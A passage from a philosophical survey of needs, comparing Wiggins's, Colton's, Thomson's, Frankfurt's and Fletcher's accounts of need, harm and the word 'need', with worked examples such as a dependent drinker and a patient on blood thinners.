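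The definition also counts too many things as needs. Every animal born a thousand years from now will be identical to itself, since everything is. This is true in every possible future, including all those in which you are unharmed, so by Wiggins's definition you need it to be true. Colton thinks this violates a central feature of needs, that having a need met is always in some way better for a person than not having it met.

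Requiring that there also be a realistic future without the thing would exclude the animals, but not similar cases. Suppose that only one drug can cure a patient's infection, and that it always turns the patient's urine orange. Her urine then turns orange in every future in which she recovers, but not in futures in which she takes no drug. The amended definition therefore implies that she needs orange urine, although the colour is only a side effect of the drug she needs.

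The definition is also flawed because it covers harm at only one time. Colton has a painful appointment tomorrow with a competent dentist, who will prevent worse trouble later. He avoids harm tomorrow only in futures where he skips the appointment. Under the definition, he therefore needs to skip it, although going is clearly better for him.

His last objection concerns risk. If a bomb triggered by random atomic decay has a 70% chance of going off soon, you need to stay away from it. But there are realistic futures in which you walk right up to it and nothing happens, so staying away isn't part of every future in which you are unharmed. The same is true of helmets, vaccines and fire insurance. It is also true of the ibuprofen question, because many people would take the tablets and come to no harm.

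### Colton's replacement

Wiggins's definition looks at many futures and asks what the good ones have in common. Colton compares just two: how your life would go with X, and how it would go without it. He calls needs of this kind "welfare needs". You now have a welfare need for X if and only if, without X, your life from now on

- would be unsatisfactory for some stretch of time, and worse during that time than it would be with X; and
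- would be worse in total than it would be with X.

"Satisfactory" stands for whatever level of welfare turns out to matter for needs. Colton would set this level at about the point where people ordinarily say life is going well, but the definition also works with a lower one.

To compare the two futures, you keep everything the same until about the time of X, change only whether X happens, and then follow the consequences. People ordinarily think this way about what would have happened if something had been different. This method solves the problem of the key, because you compare turning the key with leaving it unturned while the bomb is in working order. It also gives the right answer in the drug case, because the patient would still have recovered if she had taken the drug but her urine had stayed its usual colour. In the desert, you would be much worse off without the clothes than with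 them, since you have nothing else to keep you warm. The same is true of the fire and the buggy.

The following table applies the two conditions to some of Colton's other cases:

| What the person might be said to need | Unsatisfactory and worse for a time without it? | Worse in total without it? | A need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A painkiller for an hour-long headache | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To skip the dentist | Yes | No | No |
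| To refuse an airline's offer of cash for taking a later flight | Yes | No | No |
| To drown their sorrows in alcohol | Yes | No | No |
| A luxury on a day that is already good | No | Yes | No |

He considers two simpler conditions, each meant to work alone, and the headache and the flight show why he uses neither. The first is that you need whatever would stop the rest of your life from being unsatisfactory on average. But an hour's headache won't spoil the rest of a good life, and you still need the painkiller. The second is that you need whatever would reduce the total unsatisfactory time ahead of you. Refusing the airline's offer would do that by sparing the passenger some tedious hours at the airport, but she doesn't need to refuse, because the cash is worth more to her than avoiding the tedium.

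The first condition doesn't require X to make life satisfactory. A patient can therefore need a drug that eases severe pain without removing it, and a person in a crowded shelter can need a mattress on the floor. If harm were defined simply as being below some minimum level, neither would count as a need, because the person would be below that level with or without the help.

When a dependent drinker says "I need a drink", whether he does depends on what would happen without it. If he would have a miserable but safe evening, the drink probably fails the second condition, like other drinks taken to relieve unhappiness. If he has begun to shake and would otherwise go through a dangerous withdrawal alone, the drink might meet both conditions. But if he would otherwise get medical treatment, he would be better off without the drink, so he wouldn't need it.

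Under the definition, what someone needs also depends on the available substitutes. Colton considers the objection that nobody stranded in a desert needs a *green* dune buggy. He replies that you do need it if it is the only one you could get, but not if there is a red one nearby. Similarly, a woman in a city with free beds in two hostels needs a bed, but neither one in particular, because if she missed one she would take the other. In cases like this, Colton and Wiggins agree that only the more general need is real. They disagree when nothing suitable is available, which is when people are most likely to ask for help.

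### Two disagreements about harm

The second condition assumes that the good and bad parts of a life add up to a total. Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, argues that this misrepresents how many people understand their own lives. A person may be committed to a vocation, a relationship or a community in such a way that nothing else could make up for losing it. Suppose the airline passenger is on her way to her mother's funeral. If the airline paid her enough to miss it, her life might be better in total, and then by Colton's definition she wouldn't need to be on the plane. On Fardell's view, money may be the wrong sort of thing to make up for the loss, whatever the amount. Colton could reply that no realistic offer would be worth that much to her. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why she would find the comparison itself offensive.

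Wiggins and Colton both explain needs in terms of harm. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, instead explain harm in terms of needs. They hold that an organism is harmed, roughly, when damage to its body or bad conditions around it impair its ability to meet its needs. They want to stop mere offence from counting as a harm that could justify legal restrictions. If harm were just a bad state of mind, a person could claim to have been harmed whenever somebody's opinions upset her.

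This leads them to treat pain as a doctor does, as a symptom that usually indicates something is wrong but can mislead. For Colton, a headache that does no lasting damage still creates a need, because it makes an hour of someone's life go badly. His account seems closer to what people ordinarily mean when they say they need a painkiller. It also allows a welfare need to be quite trivial, so it is wider than the usual idea of a categorical need, which involves serious harm. Anyone who uses it to pick out serious needs still has to ask Wiggins's question about how grave the need is.

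### When harm is possible but not certain

The definition still doesn't cover the bomb with a 70% chance of going off, because you might not be harmed if you went near it. Colton gives a second version that uses expected value. The expected value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of the ways it could go, each multiplied by its probability. On this version, you need X now if X would make the expected value of some stretch of your life less unsatisfactory and would also raise the expected total value of your life from now on.

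Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary month is worth 70 points to you, a month spent recovering from a terrible injury is worth 10, and 50 is satisfactory. If you go near the bomb, the expected value of the coming month is 0.30 × 70 + 0.70 × 10 = 28 points. If you stay away, it is 70. Only staying away makes the expected value satisfactory, so you need to stay away.

Needs for future things require one more step. On Saturday, you may already need to get up early on Monday for a medical appointment, although the chances that will matter on Monday aren't settled yet. Colton asks whether it is now highly probable that getting up will meet both conditions when Monday morning comes. This test has at least one odd result. Suppose your employer may send you to a country with an epidemic in two weeks, and the vaccine takes two weeks to work. Colton thinks you need to get vaccinated soon,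 just in case, but don't yet need to be immune in two weeks, because you may well not go. This is odd because immunity is the only point of having the vaccine.

We can apply the same method to the woman on a blood thinner. Suppose she will take ibuprofen unless somebody warns her, and that she has another way to treat her headache. The real danger depends on her medicines and her health, but say that ibuprofen would raise her chance of a serious bleed this month from 1% to 5%, and that a month with a bleed is worth 10 points:

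- without the warning, the month's expected value is 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 10 = 67 points;
- with the warning, it is 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 10 = 69.4 points.

The warning is worth 2.4 points to her, so if it makes no difference to later months, it meets the second condition. But it doesn't meet the first this month, because her expected value is well above 50 both without the warning (67) and with it (69.4). With these numbers, the month's expected value would fall below satisfactory only if her chance of a bleed were more than one in three. Seat belts raise the same difficulty. Colton says he wants his account to cover them, but a driver whose life is going well can expect it to keep going well without one.

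The warning could still meet the first condition if some other stretch of her life were going to be poor anyway, such as an evening with a bad headache, and the warning made that stretch even slightly better in expectation. But it would be strange if her need for the warning depended on this, because a woman whose evening was otherwise going to be pleasant would need it just as much.

A better first condition might be that X lowers the person's *chance* of having an unsatisfactory stretch of life. The warning lowers it from 5% to 1%, so it would count as something she needs. But many things lower the chance of some misfortune by a tiny amount, so how much someone needs a precaution would depend on how far it lowers the chance and how grave the harm would be, just as the weight of an instrumental need depends on how much the means would help and how valuable the end is.

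A remaining problem is that people often don't know what the chances are. Colton imagines that you drink one of two cups of water and then learn that one of them contained a deadly poison. You would say that you need an antidote. But if you drank the harmless cup, you are in no danger, so you have no welfare need for one. Colton answers that you have a goal need instead, because you have adopted the end of improving your prospects given what you know, and getting an antidote would achieve that. He adds that *taking* a precaution may be a welfare need even when there turns out to be no danger, because acting prudently is arguably part of living well.

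This answer works for the woman who asks whether she can take ibuprofen, because her question shows that she wants to avoid a danger she isn't sure about. It works less well for someone who doesn't suspect any danger. If a stranger drinks from the harmless cup and never hears about the poison, he has no welfare need for the antidote and no goal that it would serve. But a bystander who knows that one cup was poisoned, and doesn't know which, should still offer it to him. An assistant is in a similar position when a user on a blood thinner asks only how many ibuprofen tablets to take. It can't tell whether she would bleed, so it has to use what it does know to decide whether to warn her.

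## Needs a person cannot give up: Thomson and Frankfurt

By Colton's definition, someone with an hour-long headache needs a painkiller. Garrett Thomson and Harry Frankfurt looked for a smaller group of needs that have a stronger moral claim than a wish. Both asked how much harm a person would suffer by going without something, and whether the person could get rid of the need.

### Thomson's definition

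Thomson set out his view in his 1987 book *Needs* and returned to it in *Fundamental Needs* (2005). Guy Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, quotes the definition from the later paper. A person has a fundamental need for X if X is necessary for avoiding serious harm, and if this need is also non-derivative, not specific to particular circumstances, and inescapable. The need for nourishment seems to meet all four conditions. Each of these examples fails one of them:

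- Relief from an itch isn't necessary for avoiding *serious* harm. People get itches wherever they live, can't decide not to have them and want relief for its own sake, but an itch that nobody scratches is usually just annoying.
- The need for iron is *derivative*. Everyone needs iron in every climate and society, nobody can stop needing it, and a severe shortage does serious harm. But people need it largely because their blood uses it to carry oxygen.
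- The need for an antidote is *specific to circumstances*. A man who has swallowed a deadly poison will die without one whatever he wants, but he needs it only because of what he swallowed.
- The need for heroin is *escapable*. An addicted man may suffer badly without it wherever he goes, and he may not want it as a means to anything else. But the need rests on a desire that he would be better off without.

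The second and third conditions are hard to distinguish. One could say that the poisoned man needs the antidote only because he needs a working heart, which would make his need derivative too. By the same reasoning, people need oxygen only because their cells need energy. If every such step counted, hardly any needs would be fundamental, so Thomson has to stop tracing needs back at some point. Both conditions may be best read as ways to keep the list of fundamental needs general. They don't measure how much a need matters, since the poisoned man's need is as grave as any.

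Inescapability also has two versions. McLeod, citing Thomson's book, says that a person may be able to leave an inescapable need unsatisfied but can't get rid of it. A hunger striker, for example, can refuse food but can't stop needing it. Stan Van Hooft (2007), reviewing the collection that contains Thomson's paper, reports that the test is whether the need rests on a desire that the person would be better off not having. The heroin user's need is escapable by Van Hooft's version but may not be by McLeod's, because he can't get rid of the desire tonight.

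Van Hooft's version makes fundamental needs depend on desires, which seems odd when people can want almost anything. According to Van Hooft, Thomson deals with this by distinguishing desires from the interests that motivate them. Everyone has an interest in food, but the particular food they desire depends on their circumstances. Desires can change while the interest behind them stays the same, and satisfying a desire may not serve the interest. Suppose a lonely man wants a bigger house because he thinks people will then visit him. If he has a fundamental need here, it is for company, and he will still be lonely in the bigger house if nobody comes.

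### Needs that nobody can criticise

*Fundamental Needs* lists three attractions of the concept of need. First, what a person needs is a matter of fact, but it bears on what people ought to do. Second, needs usually override other reasons. Third, needs are "unimpeachable", meaning that nobody can truthfully tell a person that they ought to have different ones. Thomson mainly wants to explain this third feature.

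If a friend wants to be famous, you might tell her, perhaps rightly, that she would do better to want something else, but you couldn't sensibly tell her that she ought not to need sleep. Fletcher quotes a remark of Thomson's that helps explain the difference. A fundamental need leaves a person only two options, having the thing or suffering serious harm. Criticizing a desire assumes that the person has another option, to stop wanting the thing.

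The claim seems to have exceptions. A doctor may tell a patient to have an operation so that he will no longer need a wheelchair, and a friend may tell a heavy drinker that he ought not to need alcohol. Thomson could reply that neither need is fundamental, because the patient's need depends on circumstances and the drinker's depends on a desire he would be better off without. This answers the objection but makes the claim nearly true by definition, since any need that a person could reasonably be told to change no longer counts as fundamental.

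The claim covers a need but not a particular way of meeting it, so a man who needs food can still be wrong to insist on steak. Thomson also says that he is directly concerned only with how much force needs have for the person who has them, not for other people. Even if nobody can criticise your need for sleep, showing that someone else should give you a bed takes a further argument.

### Standing needs and unmet needs

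Thomson uses "need" in the standing, or dispositional, sense, in which a person needs food even while eating. Philosophers disagree about what makes a need occurrent rather than dispositional. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a need is occurrent only if it is unmet. In *Knowledge of Need*, McLeod (2011) counts a need as occurrent when the person must have the thing now to avoid some detriment, even if they already have it. His own need for sleep was occurrent after several overnight bus trips in a row.

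The two definitions give different results for a patient on a ventilator, who must have oxygen this minute and is getting it from the machine. Her need is occurrent by McLeod's definition but not by the encyclopedia's. Being able to describe her case is useful because her need, though it is being met, still gives everyone a very strong reason not to unplug the machine.

The same is true of less dramatic cases. A tenant who says "I need my flat" may already be living in it. If nobody is trying to evict her, there may be nothing for anyone to do. But if she has just received an eviction notice, she needs help to keep the flat, and she needs it before she is on the street.

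### Frankfurt's three classes

Frankfurt's *Necessity and Desire* (1984) starts from the special respect that people give to claims of need, and warns against exaggerating it. It can make sense for someone to sacrifice a thing he needs badly for one he desires but doesn't need. A novelist might go short of sleep for weeks to finish a book that nobody is waiting for. So not every need takes priority over every desire.

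Frankfurt also believes that all needs are for some end. McLeod quotes his view that people need a thing only because it is "an indispensable condition for the attainment of a certain end". Brian Barry concluded from much the same premise that needs have no importance of their own. Frankfurt keeps the premise and looks for the moral difference elsewhere, in whether the person will suffer harm and whether they have control over the desire behind the need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he divides needs into three classes:

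- A *free volitional* need exists only because of a desire that the person could choose not to have. A stamp collector needs one more stamp to complete a set.
- A *constrained volitional* need exists only because of a desire that the person can't get rid of, such as an addict's desire for a drug.
- A *non-volitional* need doesn't depend on any desire. A sick person needs medicine.

Two questions are enough to classify a need. Would it still exist if the person lost all desire for the thing and for whatever it leads to? If so, it is non-volitional. If not, could the person get rid of the desire? It doesn't matter whether the person wants the thing. A sick man may long for his medicine, but he would need it just as much if he were unconscious.

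Frankfurt can't mean by an "end" only something the needy person is trying to achieve, because the unconscious man's medicine serves the end of keeping him alive even though he has no goals at the moment. McLeod's argument about plants is aimed at philosophers who think all needs are instrumental, and he counts Frankfurt among them. If an end can be an outcome that nobody has adopted, Frankfurt can agree that plants have needs of their own, and his disagreement with Wiggins is largely about words. McLeod's objection does apply to him if every end must be somebody's goal. Frankfurt's three classes don't depend on which reading is correct.

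### Harm and the Principle of Precedence

According to the encyclopedia, Frankfurt thinks that going without what they need harms people only when the need is constrained or non-volitional. He takes harm to mean becoming worse off, not just failing to gain something. A collector who doesn't get his stamp is no worse off than he was yesterday. He may be disappointed, but he could avoid that by losing interest in the set. A sick woman who doesn't get her medicine becomes worse off, and she can't prevent that by changing what she wants.

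This account has trouble with people whose lives are already bad. Suppose a woman has been in severe pain for ten years and a new drug would relieve it. Without the drug, tomorrow will be just like today, so she doesn't seem to become worse off. One reply is that each further month of pain makes her life as a whole worse, because more of a bad thing is worse than less of it. Colton avoids the problem by comparing her life with the drug to her life without it, rather than her life tomorrow to her life today.

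Frankfurt uses these ideas to limit a rule he calls the Principle of Precedence. It applies only when one person needs something that another person wants but does not need. Other things being equal, it is then morally better to meet the need than to satisfy the desire, though other considerations can outweigh the need's initial advantage. The novelist can lose sleep without violating the principle, since nobody else is competing for her sleep.

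The rule would be implausible if it covered free volitional needs. Suppose two fans want the last ticket for a concert. One simply wants to go. The other has decided to attend every concert on the tour, so she needs the ticket. If needs of this kind took precedence, she would gain a moral advantage by adopting a more demanding goal, and the other fan could cancel that advantage by adopting the same goal. Fardell quotes Frankfurt's comment that a person's need in a case like this is "his own concoction". Such a need deserves no more weight than the desire behind it.

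Fardell thinks people have less control over their goals than this suggests. A painter needs money for canvases, paint and brushes, but a critic may say she doesn't need to be a painter, because she chose to be one and could choose something else. Joseph Raz defined personal needs as the conditions for living the life a person has "set upon". Fardell accepts the critic's objection to this definition, because people often set upon careers they later drop. But Fardell argues that people don't control their true commitments in this way. If a woman has painted for forty years and can't bring herself to care about anything else as much, her need to paint may be one of Frankfurt's constrained needs, even though it began with a choice.

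### "I need a drink"

Four people might say "I need a drink" and be talking about different needs:

| Speaker | Frankfurt's class | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A thirsty walker who sees a pub | Non-volitional (a need for fluid) | Water, or most other drinks |
| An office worker who wants to unwind | Free volitional | A drink, or another way to unwind |
| A dependent drinker with a craving | Constrained volitional | A drink, or help with the craving |
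| A dependent drinker in withdrawal | Non-volitional | Medical treatment, or alcohol until he can get it |

The walker comes from McLeod, who uses him to argue that people can't simply feel what they need. The walker's thirst gives him an urge to drink, but neither feeling is a need. If he is taking a medicine that causes thirst, he may be thirsty without needing anything. If he has a stomach injury, he may need water and also need not to drink it. McLeod compares needs to medical conditions, which people infer from signs and symptoms.

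The dependent drinker's craving also shows that he wants alcohol very much, but by itself it doesn't show that he would be harmed without it. Shaking hands and sweating are better evidence. The brain adapts to long-term heavy drinking, so stopping suddenly can cause seizures and delirium, which are sometimes fatal.

Suppose his desire for alcohol vanished at noon. That evening he might still be in danger of a seizure. His need for something to prevent it would be non-volitional, like a sick person's need for medicine. The need that came from his craving would have disappeared with the desire. Before noon he had both needs, and he might have used the same four words to express either.

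The claim that he can't shed the desire is less clear. IAI News' *Are addicts truly powerless* describes Susan, an alcoholic who has stopped drinking. When an old debt or affair comes to light, she breathes deeply, goes over her reasons for staying sober, thinks of ringing her sponsor and eventually drinks. The article considers the suggestion that alcoholics are powerless because they can't stop wanting alcohol just by deciding that they would be better off without the desire. But people can't simply decide to lose many ordinary desires either, such as a dieter's desire for cake. To separate Susan from the dieter, Frankfurt's distinction has to depend on how long losing the desire would take, how much help it would require and how bad the process would be. These are matters of degree, so many desires will be neither clearly free nor clearly constrained.

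### The drink, or help with the desire

Frankfurt's classes explain why a constrained need can matter morally, but not what to do about it. The harm comes from having a strong desire and not satisfying it, so someone can prevent it by supplying what the person desires, or by helping the person lose the desire or live with it.

Supplying the needed object is often best when it is harmless. If a man can't sleep without the radio on and has never managed to change this, his family should probably let him have it on. Alcohol is different, because a drink relieves tonight's craving but helps sustain the desire that will cause tomorrow's. If the drinker isn't in danger of withdrawal, helping him with the desire seems better than giving him a drink.

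Suppose a shop has one bottle of whisky left. A customer wants it for a party, and a dependent drinker craves it. The Principle of Precedence seems to favour selling it to the drinker. Frankfurt could answer that other things aren't equal, because the whisky would harm the drinker but not the party guests. That is a good reason not to sell it to the drinker, but it depends on comparing harms, not on the class his need belongs to.

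A person's attitude to his own desire also matters. Scanlon discusses Frankfurt's example of two addicts. The unwilling addict acts on a desire that he doesn't want to act on, and so lacks an inner freedom, which is bad from his own point of view, while the willing addict is content to have the desire he acts on. An unwilling drinker who says he needs a drink is partly reporting a desire he would like to resist, so helping him resist it also helps him do what he wants. A willing drinker may regard the same help as interference. Drinking could harm both equally, but a helper has more reason to expect the unwilling drinker to welcome an offer of treatment.

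Help doesn't have to remove the craving. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* applies Frankfurt's ideas to people who stop drinking through Alcoholics Anonymous, and describes their recovery as a change from one constraint to another. A drinker who was compelled to drink comes to regard himself as bound by a resolution to stay sober today. On this account, he might still want a drink, but he could no longer bring himself to have one.

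Withdrawal calls for a different response. Doctors can prevent most of the danger with sedatives, usually benzodiazepines, but until he can see a doctor, a drink may be safer than going without. Someone who took his need for a mere craving might pour away the bottle to help him and put him in danger.

People may feel less obliged to help him because his own choices led to the dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, luck egalitarians hold that justice requires compensation for disadvantages that people aren't responsible for, so they treat needs that result from a person's lifestyle differently from needs that result from innate features or accidents. Elizabeth Anderson and other critics object that this treats people harshly for having been careless. But how a need arose doesn't affect whether someone has it. McLeod imagines a man who swallows a poisonous pill because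 he wants to need the antidote. Once he has swallowed it, he needs the antidote no matter what he wants.

Thomson's definition oddly implies that the drinker's need for treatment in the withdrawal case isn't fundamental, because it is specific to people whose bodies have adapted to alcohol. Yet the need is about as serious as any, and wishing won't remove it. Frankfurt's classes handle the case better because they group this need with other medical needs. Thomson's conditions are more suited to working out what human beings need in general than to deciding who needs immediate help.

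### How serious the harm must be

Thomson counts something as a need only if going without it would cause serious harm, and other philosophers connect needs with survival or the ability to act as an agent. Fletcher thinks these standards are all too high for ordinary claims of need, and supports this with a case he calls Flourishing Felipe. Felipe's life is going extremely well until he falls ill. Without a transplant, he will live and still be able to make choices, but he will enjoy life much less, have moderate pain for long periods and be less able to pursue his projects. Fletcher thinks Felipe is clearly right if he says "I need a transplant".

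Felipe is a counterexample to any theory on which people need only what keeps them above some fixed minimum. He is less clearly a counterexample to Thomson's theory, because losing so much looks like serious harm. Fletcher therefore considers a threshold based on how far a person's welfare would fall. He objects that its defenders must explain how large the fall has to be, and that wherever they set the threshold, someone whose loss falls just short of it will also seem to have a need. To see how this threshold differs from a fixed minimum, suppose that welfare runs from 0 to 100, the fixed minimum is 20 and a fall of 30 points or more counts as serious.

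| Person | Welfare with treatment | Welfare without it | Below the minimum? | Serious fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felipe | 90 | 45 | No | Yes |
| A patient with a milder illness | 90 | 65 | No | No |
| A patient whose life is already hard | 25 | 10 | Yes | No |

The fixed minimum excludes Felipe, and a test based on the size of the fall excludes the patient who would end up worst off. A theory could accept either test as sufficient, which would include them both. The patient with the milder illness would still not count as needing treatment, although most people would say that he needs it.

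Fletcher prefers to drop the requirement that the harm be serious. He finds it most plausible that a person needs whatever is necessary to avoid harm of any size, so someone with a headache can truly say "I need painkillers". He also argues that whenever a person will be harmed without something, it seems safe to infer that they need it. He accepts that the word "need" would then add nothing to moral thinking beyond what talk of harm could provide.

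That last consequence is one reason to keep a higher threshold for some purposes. Thomson wanted needs to be matters of priority, and a passing headache seldom is one. It also doesn't reduce a person's options in the way he describes, since lying down for an hour is usually a tolerable alternative. The Principle of Precedence would become much less attractive if every small harm counted. Suppose two neighbours share a courtyard. One wants to hold her daughter's wedding party there, and the other needs it quiet because he has a slight headache. Without a threshold, his need would start with an advantage over her wish, although it would presumably lose that advantage at once.

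Another reason is the burden that meeting needs can place on other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry about "bottomless pits". There will always be more treatments that could prolong or improve lives, and meeting every medical need would overburden the people who had to pay. The burden would be far larger if they also had to meet the needs of people in other countries. One response is that only extreme need, where life or serious bodily harm is at stake, obliges strangers to help. Milder needs, and psychological needs such as the need for love, would then be the responsibility of people who already have some connection with the person.

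Kimberley Brownlee disagrees about psychological needs. She argues that people have a general duty to associate with someone who is socially deprived if nobody else has a special responsibility to do so. If she is right, a high threshold may leave out serious harms because they aren't physical. A man who hasn't spoken to anyone for months may be in no immediate danger but still be much worse off than someone with a broken arm.

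The encyclopedia also points out that the "bottomless pit" objection assumes a need must either override everything else or have no force. A need's weight can vary with the burden of meeting it, the resources available and the relationship between the people involved. If it can also vary with the need's gravity, there is less reason to deny that small needs are needs. Felipe can truly say that he needs a transplant, and a hospital with only one organ can still give it to a patient who would otherwise die. The person with the headache needs a painkiller, and a stranger with a packet in her bag should offer one, because doing so would be almost no burden to her.

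## Whether the word "need" shows which kind is meant

People can say "I need" whether they need a transplant or a synonym. If the word had a separate meaning for serious needs, or if people reported those needs in a different kind of sentence, a listener could sort many requests by their wording alone. Philosophers disagree about how many meanings "need" has and how much the surrounding grammar matters.

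### Whether every need claim is an abbreviation

Brian Barry's view that needs get all their weight from ends often goes with the linguistic claim that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y". Philosophers call such a sentence elliptical, because the hearer has to fill in what the speaker left out. Antony Flew took this view in *The Politics of Procrustes* (1981). McLeod quotes his remark that when he says he needs something, "it is never inept to ask: 'What for?'" Flew's examples were needing food and drink to maintain life and health, and needing a lift to get to Manchester in the morning.

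Ellipsis is common and usually does no harm. Brandon compares need claims to directions that use "left" and "right", which have no definite meaning until the hearer knows which way to face. People manage well with such directions because which way to face is usually obvious.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two sentences to test whether all need claims work like this. If someone says "Mary needs a hat", it makes sense to ask what for. The answer, "to avoid getting sunburnt", is informative because she might have wanted a hat for some other reason. But if someone says that the baby needs its nappy changed, asking "What for?" would be bizarre. A speaker could name a purpose, but anyone who knows what babies and nappies are would learn nothing from it.

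The contrast is real, but it doesn't match the difference between instrumental and categorical needs. Sunburn is a harm, so Mary's hat protects her welfare just as the clean nappy protects the baby's. If a man holding a bottle of wine says "I need a corkscrew", his need is instrumental, but nobody has to ask what for. Asking "What for?" sounds odd whenever the hearer already knows the answer, whatever kind of need it is.

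Brandon uses a similar idea to defend the elliptical view. He thinks that when a speaker doesn't name a purpose and hearers can't guess a particular one, they assume it is survival or the avoidance of harm, because they can do so without knowing anything special about the person. On this account, "Brown needs food" seems complete only because everyone assumes the same purpose, and they may assume a different one if Brown is giving a party this evening.

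### What "needed for something" leaves open

McLeod accepts that people may need everything they need for something. He denies that this makes all needs depend on goals, and separates four theses that philosophers such as Flew tend to hold together:

1. Whenever someone needs a thing, there is something they need it for.
2. Every true claim that "A needs X" is short for "A needs X in order to F".
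3. F always stands for an end, goal or purpose.
4. Every need exists because of an end, goal or purpose, which may belong to the one who has the need or to another being.

Each thesis goes further than the ones before it. Even if people always need things for something, "A needs X" could still be a complete statement. Everyone who buys a hat buys it from somebody, but "I bought a hat" isn't an abbreviation. Even if need claims are abbreviations, the missing part could be an outcome, such as staying alive, that nobody has adopted as a goal. And even if every need comes with a goal, it doesn't follow that the need exists because of the goal. Barry and Flew conclude that all needs are instrumental, which is the fourth thesis, but the fact that "What for?" always has an answer supports only the first.

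Alan White's *Modal Thinking* (1975), which Brandon follows, shows that someone can accept some of the theses without accepting the others. White accepted the first two, but he seems to have meant any outcome by "end-state", and he thought some needs have nothing to do with anyone's mind.

Flew's argument assumes that a need is hypothetical, so that you must have the thing *if* you want what it leads to. McLeod replies that "If I want to breathe, I must have oxygen" is true only because oxygen is necessary for breathing, whether or not the speaker wants to breathe. Similarly, "Brown has to eat in order to survive" means only that he can't survive without eating, and "in order to" doesn't imply that survival is his goal.

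Someone might try to rescue the fourth thesis by using "purpose" more loosely, so that a root has the purpose of taking up water. McLeod thinks this gets the explanation backwards, since the root has that function only because the plant already needs water.

### Two senses of "need", or one

Wiggins thought that "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, the purpose could be almost anything, and a hearer may have to ask what it is. In the absolute sense, "the purpose is already fixed" by the meaning of the word, which is to avoid harm. A speaker who says "the baby needs its nappy changed" in this sense has therefore already mentioned the purpose. Wiggins thought this also explained why such claims have special force in argument.

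He could point out that people seem to affirm and deny the same need. In an example that Brandon adapts from him, we might agree that Mary needs $200 to buy a dress, but add that she doesn't really need $200, because she can do well enough without the dress. If "need" has two senses, this isn't a contradiction. Brandon replies that ellipsis explains this equally well. The supermarket can be on the left for one driver and not for another, but we don't conclude from this that "left" has two meanings.

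Fletcher objects that the supposed ambiguity is unlike ordinary ones. A river bank and a bank that holds your money share only the word, whereas every need claim seems to be about what is necessary. A common test for ambiguity supports him. Saying that a rower and a cashier both work near "the bank" would be a joke if one meant the river and the other the building. But "She needs a visa and somewhere to sleep" sounds normal, even though it combines an instrumental need with a categorical one.

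Two senses also wouldn't be enough. Fletcher's other examples include "Triangles need three sides", "America needs campaign finance reform" and "Blatter needs to be punished" (Blatter is the former head of world football). None is obviously about a means to somebody's goal or about avoiding harm to the subject. Adding a new sense for each would soon make the word impossible to learn.

Wiggins and Brandon also disagree about what a theory of "need" should do in public debate. Wiggins worried about planners who said Britain needed more motorways. In his absolute sense of "need", the claim is probably false, because people could avoid harm without more motorways. Brandon thinks the planners meant that life couldn't go on much as before without the roads, which might be true. He thinks it would be more useful to ask whether keeping life much the same was worth the cost. He also worries that officials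 can interpret harm as narrowly as they like. King Lear, for example, could have survived without his hundred knights, so someone who kept asking "Do you really need that?" could have justified taking them all away.

### One meaning, with a standard from the context

Fletcher proposes that "need" works like "must". "You must give it back" is a moral claim in some contexts and a claim about the law or the rules of a game in others, but "must" means the same thing each time. The two words are also closely linked, since it sounds contradictory to say "Hillary must have water but she doesn't need it" unless the speaker has changed standards halfway through.

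This idea comes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, argued that "must" is always relative to something, and first defined it using logical consequence. On that definition, you must do something, in view of the law, if the law logically implies that you do it. She then dealt with a difficulty. Contradictory statements imply everything, so if two laws conflicted, everyone would have to do everything. Her later version avoids this by ranking possibilities instead. Applied to "need", it works like this:

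1. Take the possible futures that fit the actual circumstances, including history and the laws of nature.
2. Take a standard from the context. This is a set of ideals, such as laws, somebody's goals or the conditions of their welfare.
3. Rank the futures by that standard. One is better than another if it meets every ideal that the other meets, and at least one more.
4. Keep the best futures, meaning those that no other future beats.
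5. "A needs X" is true if A has X in all of them.

Suppose Tom's goal is to be at work by ten. The 9:15 train would get him there at 9:50 for £5, and a taxi would get him there at 9:40 for £40. The next train would cost £5 but make him late. The best futures are those in which he takes the 9:15 or the taxi, so it is false that he needs to catch the 9:15. Either of two changes would make the claim true without changing the meaning of "need". If the taxi drivers are on strike, the futures with a taxi drop out at step 1. If the taxis are running but Tom wants to spend less than £10, only the 9:15 meets both ideals.

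The standard can change even more than this. Fletcher describes three situations in which someone might say "Hillary needs water":

| Situation | Standard | What the sentence means |
|---|---|---|
| A dystopian government makes citizens carry water at all times | The law | She has water in every future in which she obeys the law |
| She is extremely dehydrated | Her welfare | She gets water in every future in which she avoids harm |
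| It is time to water her prize plants | Her goal | She has water in every future in which she waters them |

The sentence is the same in each row, so Fletcher concludes that its grammatical form can't show which kind of necessity the speaker means.

He also argues that the standard behind a serious need is welfare rather than morality. An unconscious, dehydrated woman whom nobody can reach still needs water, even though morality doesn't require anyone to give it to her.

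Like Wiggins's definition, this theory implies that people need whatever is true in every future. Fletcher accepts that "Hillary needs 2 + 2 = 4" is true, but thinks it is odd to say.

"Must" may also be too strong a model for many everyday needs. *Needs of the mind* denies that "A needs X to achieve O" means that X is necessary for O. It suggests that the sentence means, as a first approximation, that X is the best thing for A to use. A hammer may suit the job better than a heavy screwdriver without being the only thing that works. This reading fits many of the requests that people make to assistants. A writer who says she needs a synonym wants the word that suits her sentence best, and her claim isn't false just because another word would do. The reading fits claims of serious need less well, since a man who says he needs insulin doesn't mean that it suits him better than the alternatives.

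### Needing something and having a need

Fletcher considers "need" only as a verb. Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of ‘Need’*, compares it with the noun and finds that sentences which look equivalent can come apart:

- An evil king orders Tom's execution. He can truly say "Tom needs to be executed", but "Tom has a need to be executed" sounds false.
- Tom is addicted to heroin and suffering from withdrawal. His doctor can truly say "Tom has a need to shoot up", but "Tom needs to shoot up" sounds false.
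- "The noise needs to be kept below 80 dB" is fine, but "The noise has a need to be kept below 80 dB" isn't.

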